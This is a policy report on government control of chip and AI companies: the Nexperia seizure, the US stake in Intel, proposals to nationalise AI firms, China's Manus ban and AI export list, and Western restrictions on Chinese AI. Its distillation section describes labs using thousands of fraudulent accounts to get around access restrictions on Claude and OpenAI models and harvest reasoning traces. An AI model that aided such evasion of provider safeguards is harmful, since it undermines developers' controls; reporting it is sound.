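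On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, which is meant to secure supplies in an emergency. No minister had used it this way before. His order let him block or reverse decisions about Nexperia's assets, technology and management for a year. He feared that Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive, was moving its production and knowledge to China.

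American pressure may also have contributed to the Dutch order. BIS had put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024, and the 50 per cent ownership rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia the day before the order. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would probably have to leave for Nexperia to get an exemption. Karremans denied acting at Washington's request.

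The day after the order, Nexperia's European executives asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes inside companies, to remove Zhang. The judges suspended him at once. A week later they gave an independent director the deciding vote on the board and put an administrator in charge of almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia, so Wingtech still owned the company but could no longer run it. The judges were concerned about conflicts of interest, including large wafer orders that Zhang had made Nexperia place with another company he controlled.

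MOFCOM retaliated on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. That plant finished most of the company's chips, so Beijing could stop even those made in Hamburg from reaching German carmakers. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico and reduced it elsewhere in North America, and Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages. Carmakers cannot quickly switch suppliers, even for a part this cheap, because they have to test the replacement first.

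The governments settled their part of the dispute in November. After Trump met Xi Jinping on 30 October, China began to exempt chips for civilian use from its ban, and the United States suspended the ownership rule. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. He had intervened under a law about the availability of goods, but within weeks his intervention had helped to make the chips scarce. It may still have stopped a transfer of technology, though that is harder to measure than lost production at car factories.

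Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia, because the Amsterdam judges had acted separately from the minister and kept their measures in place. In February 2026 they ordered a full investigation. By then Nexperia had in effect split. The Dutch headquarters had stopped supplying wafers to the Chinese plant, and the Chinese management no longer followed instructions from headquarters.

Both sides have since sued in their home courts. In May, Wingtech and a subsidiary announced a claim in Guangdong that they valued at about €1 billion (EconoTimes' *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court* (2026)). The Dongguan court then froze about €270 million of assets, including Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries (Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026)). Nexperia said the freeze would not affect its daily operations. In November it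 sued Wingtech, its own Chinese unit and Zhang in the Netherlands for damages it estimates at $2 billion, and won an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)).

On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no force in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). By then its shares had lost more than 70 per cent of their value that year (Yicai Global, *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026).

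The court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. The officials deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). A sale could turn Wingtech's temporary loss of control into a permanent loss of ownership, more than a year after the government suspended its order.

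### Intel

The US government got its stake in Intel by agreement, after putting some pressure on the company. Intel had fallen behind TSMC in making advanced chips and was counting on federal grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Tan met him four days later. On 22 August Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million new shares to the government, about 9.9 per cent of the company.

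The government valued the deal at $8.9 billion but added no new money. It had already awarded Intel $5.7 billion in grants that it had not yet paid, and another $3.2 billion under a programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon. Intel's shareholders thus gave up a tenth of the company for money it had expected to receive without giving up equity. The government paid $20.47 a share, when the market price was $24.80. In return, Intel could get the money sooner and escaped some of the grants' conditions, including profit-sharing.

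Formally, the government has little say in how Intel runs its business. It has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. It also received a five-year warrant to buy another 5 per cent of the shares at $20 each if Intel's ownership of its chip factories falls below 51 per cent. The warrant discourages Intel from selling the factories, because the government could then buy shares cheaply at other shareholders' expense. The government's informal influence is greater, since it licenses Intel's exports and buys its chips.

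The CHIPS Act provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees, and does not clearly allow the government to take shares in exchange. An earlier case suggests that a legal challenge to the Intel stake would be difficult. During the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve demanded almost 80 per cent of the insurer AIG in exchange for a rescue loan. In *Starr International v. United States* (2015), a judge found that no law allowed this but awarded no damages to the shareholder who had sued. An appeals court later ruled that the shareholder had no right to bring the claim. Intel had consented to the government's stake and had no reason to sue.

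The administration has since used the same method with smaller companies. In late 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take shares in Vulcan Elements, which makes rare-earth magnets, and offered up to $150 million for equity in xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chipmaking.

### Proposals for AI developers

On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, wanted to go further. Anthropic stayed out. Trump later argued that people would like AI better if they shared in the profits, and that a stake would make them rich (Hale (2026), *'It would make 'em rich'*). Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies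 to give the US government* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that by July Sam Altman was suggesting each leading developer give 5 per cent of its equity to American sovereign funds.

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the government to take over AI companies completely. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left to "oligarchs".

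These proposals address different concerns. A 5 per cent stake would give the public some of the profits but almost no say in what a company builds or releases. It might also protect the companies, because a government that owns shares loses money when it restricts their products. If the government had owned part of Anthropic in June, it would have shared the cost of switching off Fable. Someone who fears the technology itself, as Ackerman does, needs the government to control the companies, which requires a majority of the votes or a law that lets it give orders.

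Companies can give shares away, but Congress would probably have to create a fund to hold them and decide who votes the shares. The Intel method of taking shares in return for promised grants is harder to repeat with AI developers, because the government has not promised them grants on that scale. It could ask for shares in exchange for contracts or export licences, but that would raise the same objections as Nvidia's revenue share.

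The president cannot seize a company without authority from Congress. The Supreme Court ruled this in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), after Harry Truman took over the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Defense Production Act no longer lets the president requisition property. A section of the Military Selective Service Act still lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain military orders, but Congress wrote it for factories. AI developers often rent their data centres, and "plant" probably does not cover a model's weights or a company's shares. Full nationalisation would almost certainly need a new law.

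The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair value for property it takes. Taking over a developer worth $1 trillion would cost roughly a year of American defence spending. Congress could instead regulate the companies heavily, which would cost far less, but a rule that removed nearly all of a company's value might also count as a taking.

The government could buy an AI company's weights, computers and patents, but it could not make the researchers stay. Many of them could find work at a competitor or abroad, and a state laboratory offering civil-service pay would struggle to replace them. This objection is strongest if the government takes only one company. If it took all of them, American researchers would have fewer places to go. The government could also pay market salaries, as some state-owned companies do.

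Adam Thierer makes the broader case against state control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He notes that each major revolution in information technology has led to calls for central management or public ownership, always with the same argument about powerful technology. His history is a good reason to distrust the argument in general, but it leaves out nuclear weapons, which the government has owned from the start and which few people would hand to private companies. Much of the disagreement is about whether advanced AI is more like the internet or nuclear weapons.

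A government that owned the best models would also face fewer people who could refuse its demands. Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon's terms because it answered to its own board, whereas the head of a state laboratory would have had to comply or resign. Supporters of nationalisation can reply that voters did not choose Anthropic's board, and that the next company to face such a demand may accept it, as some of Anthropic's competitors did.

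## China's controls on its own AI companies and on foreign suppliers

The Chinese government owns little of the country's leading AI developers, but it has a say in who buys them, who funds them and which of their technologies leave the country. In 2026 it made Meta give up an AI company that Meta had already bought, and it proposed export controls on China's most advanced models. It also has power over foreign companies because Chinese refineries process most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and chipmaking equipment.

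### Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, such as browsing the web and writing reports. Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched it in March 2025. That summer the company moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

The move made commercial sense because a Singapore company could more easily take American money and sell to Western customers. Benchmark, a Californian venture capital firm, had led an investment that valued Manus at $500 million, and the US Treasury reportedly asked whether the deal broke the new American limits on funding Chinese AI. By the end of the year Manus had subscriptions worth $100 million a year, growing by 20 per cent a month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. Meta bought the company on 29 December for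 about $2 billion and began adding its technology to the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

Within weeks, in January 2026, MOFCOM announced that it would check the deal against the rules on technology exports and overseas investment. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, opened a security review. In March the authorities barred Manus's chief executive and chief scientist from leaving China, according to Rallies' *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Manus Acquisition Citing Security Concerns*, a summary of news reports. On 27 April the NDRC prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw, in a one-line statement that did not name Meta (OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026)).

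The decision came from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) calls it probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under the 2021 review rules. Those rules require foreign investors to notify the office before they take control of a business in certain important fields, including information technology and "key technologies". They also cover indirect investment and let the office order the parties to reverse a completed deal.

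The rules less clearly cover the purchase of a company in Singapore. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the NDRC referred to the Manus "project" rather than to a legal entity, apparently to reach the Chinese business behind the Singapore one. The best argument for the NDRC is that a buyer of the Singapore parent indirectly acquires whatever staff, software and subsidiaries remain in China. This argument is weaker the more of the company has left China. No court will settle the point, because the decision is final and the NDRC gave no reasons.

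Trivium China's *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* notes that officials chose this little-known review over antitrust or export-control law. Both alternatives look harder to use. In an export-control case, officials would have had to identify a listed technology that had left China, but Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Antitrust merger review focuses on competition and mostly concerns companies with large sales in China, where Manus had few customers.

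Reversing the deal was slow. When the NDRC ruled, Meta had already paid, and Manus's staff had joined Meta (Quartz, 2026). By June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). In August Manus told "certain users" that it would delete everything they had created since the acquisition, and gave them until 23 August to make copies. The founders then took back control of what they called an "independent agent lab". Its ownership remained unsettled, and China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talk that Tencent might become its largest shareholder.

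The NDRC could not easily have enforced its order in California or Singapore, but Meta had reasons to comply. Two of Manus's leaders were reportedly unable to leave China. Meta also earned about $18 billion in 2024 from Chinese customers, mostly companies advertising to buyers abroad, even though China blocks Facebook.

Many Chinese founders had seen a move to Singapore as a way to become acceptable to American investors, a practice known as "Singapore washing". O'Melveny warns that a company stays within Beijing's reach if its core technology, founders or research facilities came from mainland China or still have links there. Even founders who cut those links cannot change where their technology came from, so anyone who hopes to sell a business to an American company may need to leave China before starting it. If the most ambitious founders do that, China will lose some of the people the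 NDRC's decision was meant to keep.

Beijing blocked the sale of Manus to an American buyer, but it did not order the company back to China or stop it from selling to customers abroad. Many founders and early investors expect to make their money by selling to an American company. Manus's founders and investors can still look for a Chinese buyer or list the company in Hong Kong.

### Staff, money and shareholders

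Chinese officials also influence AI companies through both published rules and private instructions, and outsiders know about the private instructions only from press reports.

Chinese authorities do not publish how often they use the exit and entry law to keep AI staff in the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. These reports are plausible because the law allows such restrictions, but they do not show how many people the restrictions affect.

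The NDRC announced in April that it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies more closely, and it can block a deal under the 2021 rules. Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese agencies also told the developers Moonshot AI and StepFun to refuse American money unless they had clearance in advance. ByteDance reportedly faces similar limits. Such instructions save the government a formal review because the companies turn investors away themselves.

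The best-known developers can probably manage without American investors. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026 from Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Smaller companies may find it harder to replace American money.

Since March 2023, companies that want to list abroad, including in Hong Kong, have had to file with China's securities regulator, and the government can stop a listing that it thinks would endanger national security. AI developers can still list abroad, as Zhipu and MiniMax did in Hong Kong in January 2026. China also reviews some of its companies' foreign investments. According to Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, violators face fines on top of any penalties under the export-control and data laws, and the authorities can refer serious cases for prosecution.

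State shareholdings are easier to document because they appear in company registers. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. Such a stake is often called a "golden share" because it gives the holder far more influence than its size suggests. Some local governments make investments of a more ordinary size, and in 2025 investment companies belonging to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu.

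Chinese company law also requires companies to support the activities of Communist Party organisations among their staff. A party committee has no vote on the board of a private company, and its influence is hard to measure from outside. Officials can block a listing, a foreign investor or an executive's trip abroad, so executives have good reason to listen to them whether or not their company has a party committee.

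### The draft export list of October 2026

Chinese officials started private talks in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options that ranged from registering basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside the country. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) asked companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu how to keep Chinese technology and promising start-ups out of Western hands, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

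On 16 October MOFCOM and the science ministry published a milder plan, which would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the catalogue that the government had used in 2020 to gain a say over TikTok's algorithm. Companies may not export technologies in the catalogue's prohibited section and need a licence for those in its restricted section. They may export anything else after registering the contract, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains.

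Most of what is publicly known about how the AI controls would work comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, whose explanation Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, summarised:

| | Export banned | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Trained on "core data" | Trained on "important data", or above one of three limits |
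| AI agents | Built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Above a set level of performance |

China's data security law defines core data as data that concerns national security, the basis of the economy or major public interests. Important data is a broader and less sensitive category. The three limits for large models are more than 10^26 operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a capability among the top ten in the world. The list also includes chip design and the fast connections between chips in large clusters.

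The compute limit matches the one in the American AI Diffusion Rule. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) names two models above the parameter limit, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max. A developer can count its own operations and parameters, but its place in the top ten depends on what competitors release and which ranking the ministry uses.

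**What counts as an export.** Chinese regulations define a technology export as a transfer abroad through trade, investment or technical cooperation, including by licence. The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through programming interfaces (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the exemption also covers websites, apps, online software services and "lightweight" installations on a customer's own computers, and that "AI companies can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual."

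This exemption is nearly the opposite of the US position in June, when the Commerce Department treated foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5 as requiring an export licence. It suits Chinese developers, who want foreign customers and would lose them under a rule like the American one.

The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. A new open-source release gets an automatic licence, which Yuyuan Tantian described as "immediate reporting and export". The developer does not have to wait for a decision, but the ministry learns what is being released and by whom. To stop such releases later, officials could end the automatic licences and keep the rest of the system.

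**Registration.** The government took public comments on the draft until 15 November, but anyone exporting a listed technology must already register first, until the final list takes effect. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a Berlin consultancy, who noted that the duty applied at once, even to exports already under way. It also quotes a trade lawyer, Ting Peng, who warned that the duty could affect cross-border investments and company sales. Under such a duty, a company that moved abroad, as Manus did, might have to tell the ministry which technology it was taking.

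Within a week Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The wording suggests that registration involves some approval, since just sending a notice would not give a company any rights. MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some unreleased ones, according to Cailian Press's *DeepSeek and MiniMax complete registration to take AI models abroad* (2026, in Chinese). The founder of a start-up that sells to businesses abroad told Cailian Press that companies had previously had to guess the legal limits and had held back to be safe.

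### A restricted model on servers in Singapore

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou has a closed model with 2.5 trillion parameters, which it trained without core or important data. The model is over the parameter limit, so it is restricted. The laboratory wants to serve customers in Singapore and can do so in several ways:

| What the laboratory does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Runs the model in Hangzhou and sells access over the internet | Not an export |
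| Copies the weights to its own data centre in Singapore | Export with an automatic licence |
| Gives the weights to a Singapore bank, which runs the full model itself | Export that needs an ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Export with an automatic licence |

If the laboratory sells access from its own data centre in Singapore, its customers' use is exempt, but copying the weights there still counts as exporting the model. Yuyuan Tantian listed Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad among the cases that get automatic licences. Servers rented from an American cloud company may not count as the laboratory's own centre, so the laboratory would be wise to ask the ministry first.

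The bank would have to wait longest, up to about nine weeks plus the time spent negotiating. Under China's general rules for restricted technology, the government has up to 30 working days to decide whether the laboratory may negotiate the export. After the two sides sign a contract, the government has up to 15 more working days to issue the licence.

The laboratory could avoid that wait by publishing the weights, which the bank could then download. The draft therefore gives developers a small incentive to release their best models openly, but a company that makes its money from licences would lose more by giving the model away than by waiting nine weeks.

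Before any final list takes effect, the laboratory would have to register all three kinds of export. If it had trained the model on core data, all three would be banned. It is less clear whether the laboratory could still sell access from Hangzhou, because Yuyuan Tantian described that exemption only for restricted models.

American rules also apply if the servers contain Nvidia chips. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2,500 gigabytes. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so one copy of the model fits on three eight-chip servers. If the chips were already in Singapore, the laboratory could run 31 copies on rented H200s and stay under the 759-chip limit in the American rule of November 2026.

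### Rare earths and the trade truce

China's strongest measure against foreign suppliers was the export controls it announced on 9 October 2025, which covered rare earths, batteries and very hard industrial materials. According to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, China's commerce ministry for the first time required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence for shipments between two other countries.

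The rules covered certain foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value, or if the maker had used Chinese rare-earth technology. A German company would have needed Beijing's permission to sell a factory in Arizona a magnet with 0.1 per cent of its value in Chinese dysprosium. The equivalent American threshold is usually 25 per cent. MOFCOM also copied the American 50 per cent rule on subsidiaries, which BIS had introduced ten days earlier. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) notes that MOFCOM's spokesman presented the controls partly as a response to that rule.

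MOFCOM aimed part of the package at AI. It planned to review applications case by case if the materials were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or AI with potential military uses (Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025)). Nearly all AI processors fall within the logic chip category, so Beijing could have slowed Nvidia's suppliers without acting against Nvidia directly.

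The controls on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths*, but they never took effect. Trump and Xi agreed a truce on 30 October, and MOFCOM suspended the October package for a year. The April 2025 licence requirement for seven rare earths stayed in place. Pillsbury advised companies to keep tracing the Chinese materials in their supply chains because MOFCOM could reactivate the rules.

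The two governments have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027, but it covers only some of their measures. On 22 June 2026 MOFCOM added ten American organisations to its export control list (CTILS's *China's Export Control and Counter-Sanctions Regime*). In August it tightened its review of drone parts bound for the United States (CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*).

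### Nvidia's antitrust case and the threat of November 2026

China's market regulator had an antitrust case open against Nvidia while other Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying its chips. The regulator began the investigation in December 2024, a week after Washington tightened its chip controls. In 2020, it had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025, while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law.

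The condition was difficult for Nvidia to meet because American export controls forbade it to supply some of the products that Chinese customers wanted. The regulator can fine a company up to 10 per cent of a year's sales. If it counted only sales in China, as Chinese authorities did when they fined the American chip designer Qualcomm in 2015, the maximum would have been about $1.7 billion, based on Nvidia's sales there in the year to January 2025. Nvidia could afford that, and the case was more useful to Beijing as a concession to offer in negotiations. After the October truce, the White House announced that China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

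In November 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) threatened countermeasures against the American rule on renting chips abroad. Two days later, Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, a rare honour, and Trump called him a friend. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Beijing attributed the new restrictions to divisions within the Trump administration, which gave it a reason to stay close to the president.

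MOFCOM could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States end on 27 November as scheduled. It extended the suspension, but only by two months. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects a harder period after the new Congress meets in January, because Democrats want stricter controls on advanced chips.

### Stated aims and outside readings

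MOFCOM says its October 2026 draft is meant to protect security, prevent "misuse and abuse" and keep AI under human control. It describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted there, gave a more commercial reason. He said some countries restrict China's research while pressing it to hand over technology, and that an up-to-date list keeps China's best work from being "cherry-picked".

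Outside analysts also see the draft mainly as part of the competition between states. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told Chan that it could be a response to Western demands for national control over key technologies. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, thought the draft showed how fragile the truce was and might provoke American retaliation. The draft appeared three weeks after Trump and Xi met in Washington and launched talks on AI (ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026)). Xu was calmer, pointing out that most controls do not amount to bans.

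The draft's contents fit Cui's explanation better than the ministry's concern about misuse. A criminal can misuse a model through a website, which the draft exempts, or by downloading it, which the draft allows with an automatic licence. The top-ten test identifies the models that foreign competitors would most like to obtain, but it has little to do with danger. A model that could help design a weapon would no longer meet the test once ten better models existed, although it would be just as dangerous.

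The security aim is more convincing for models trained on core data, because researchers can sometimes extract parts of a model's training data. It also easily explains a ban on exporting agents built for China's defence networks, since most governments would restrict agents built for their own.

No published document lists retaining talent as an aim, but it explains much of what officials did in the Manus case. By 2026 the company's software was already running in Singapore and inside Meta's products, so the NDRC could do little about the technology, but it could still stop the founders from working for Meta and discourage other Chinese engineers from following them.

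## Restrictions on Chinese AI companies in Western markets

While Beijing was deciding which AI technology could be exported, other governments were restricting Chinese AI companies. The United States barred some of them from buying American technology, and about a dozen governments barred DeepSeek's chatbot from official devices. These governments have done much less to restrict the models that Chinese companies publish for anyone to download, which many American businesses now use.

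### Zhipu and the two American lists

On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put ten companies in the Zhipu group on the Entity List. Zhipu, a Beijing developer that also trades as Z.AI, makes the GLM family of language models. BIS's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) explains the decision in one sentence, saying that the group had advanced China's "military modernization through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". BIS did not publish its evidence.

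BIS generally denies licences to supply companies on the list, as Malay Mail (2025) reported. The restriction applies only to supplying these companies, so an American business can still download Zhipu's models or pay to use them.

Zhipu replied that the decision "lacked factual basis" and would not substantially affect its business, according to TechCentral (2025). The second claim was plausible, because the general chip controls had already cut Zhipu off from Nvidia's best processors, and it had raised about $410 million the month before. In January 2026 it raised roughly $560 million more by listing its shares in Hong Kong. The same month it released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips.

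Zhipu still depends on American technology, though. On 23 November 2026 it released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, but its next flagship, GLM-5.5, was late. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the new American rule on rented chips could delay GLM-5.5 into 2027. If so, Zhipu was still relying on American chips, presumably rented abroad, almost two years after BIS listed it.

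BIS has since listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur. In November 2026 it added a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, along with companies linked to Megaspeed (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026)). BIS cited a risk that these companies would divert chips but did not say that any of them had done so (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026)).

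DeepSeek is not on the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the interagency committee approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025. The Trump administration then held the listings back to avoid friction with Beijing. Whether a company is listed therefore depends partly on trade talks, so absence from the list is weak evidence that officials consider a company safe.

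The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies", which by late 2026 included Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Congress's broad definition of the term covers companies that the Chinese military owns or controls, and those that contribute to China's defence industry through "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces.

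| | Entity List | Pentagon list |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Sales of American goods and technology to the company | The Pentagon's purchases from the company, since June 2026; indirect purchases of its products follow in June 2027 |
| What it leaves alone | Americans' purchases from the company | Sales to the company, and private business with it |
| How a company gets off | A unanimous vote of the interagency committee | A decision by the Pentagon, or a lawsuit |

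A company can realistically challenge a Pentagon listing in court, because Congress exempted export controls from ordinary judicial review but not the Pentagon's list. The phone maker Xiaomi won an injunction in 2021 against its designation under an earlier version of the list, and the Pentagon removed the company two months later. Courts still examine these designations, and in August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the sensor maker Hesai. Zhipu has no comparable way to get off the Entity List, which is part of export controls.

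### Bans on DeepSeek's chatbot

DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store in late January 2025, a week after the company released its R1 model. Its privacy policy said that it stored users' data in China. Governments began to restrict it within days:

| Place | Date | Measure | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | The data regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Data protection |
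| Taiwan | January 2025 | Ban in government agencies | Security, with concerns about censorship |
| Texas | January 2025 | Ban on state devices | Security |
| Australia | February 2025 | Ban on federal government devices | Security |
| South Korea | February to April 2025 | Suspension of new downloads | Data protection |
| Germany | June 2025 | Berlin's data regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal | Data transfers to China |
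| Czech Republic | July 2025 | Ban in public administration | Security |

In the United States, several federal agencies and states told their staff not to use DeepSeek's app. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

A company can sometimes fix a data-protection problem, as DeepSeek did in South Korea. The regulator there found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance without their consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers and revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to Korean stores after about ten weeks. In Italy, DeepSeek instead told the regulator that it did not operate there and that European law did not apply to it, an answer the regulator called "completely insufficient". The Berlin regulator objected that DeepSeek had not shown that data sent to China would have protection equivalent to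 that in the EU. Because the regulator could not easily fine a company with no European office, it turned to the two app stores, which had to decide whether to remove the app.

The security objection to DeepSeek rests on Chinese law, so the company can do little about it. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and no privacy policy can override it. Banning DeepSeek from government devices guards against that risk with little disruption, since officials can use other chatbots.

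Censorship is a separate concern. DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square and repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan. Taiwan's government had a clear reason to keep such a system out of its offices, but most democracies allow private citizens to read propaganda.

All these measures apply to a service that DeepSeek runs. If a hospital in Milan downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, DeepSeek receives no data, so most of the data-protection case for restrictions no longer applies. Some of the censorship remains because DeepSeek trained it into the model.

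### The accusations of distillation

American developers also accuse their Chinese competitors of distilling American models. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers in bulk (Just Security). Yusuf Mahmood, who testified to the committee in April, quoted OpenAI's description of "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines".

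Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these messages to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some requests were for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which would be useful for teaching another model to reason. Others were for Claude to grade answers, so that the grades could guide another model's training.

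Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests, the infrastructure they used and, in some cases, what other companies in the industry had seen on their platforms. Some of the request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These details are specific enough to be credible, but Anthropic did not publish the records behind them, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It also uses the accusation to argue for chip controls, which it has long supported.

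In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger distillation campaign against Claude and told senators about 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

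The US government has endorsed the accusation that Chinese AI companies run industrial-scale distillation campaigns. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of such campaigns in an April memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

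The dates in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists a dozen American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released one of them, GPT-5, in August 2025, and Anthropic released another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at the end of September. DeepSeek had published V3 and R1 by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but then the dates they give for the distillation are wrong. The inconsistency does not refute the accusation, but it is a good reason to want to see the evidence.

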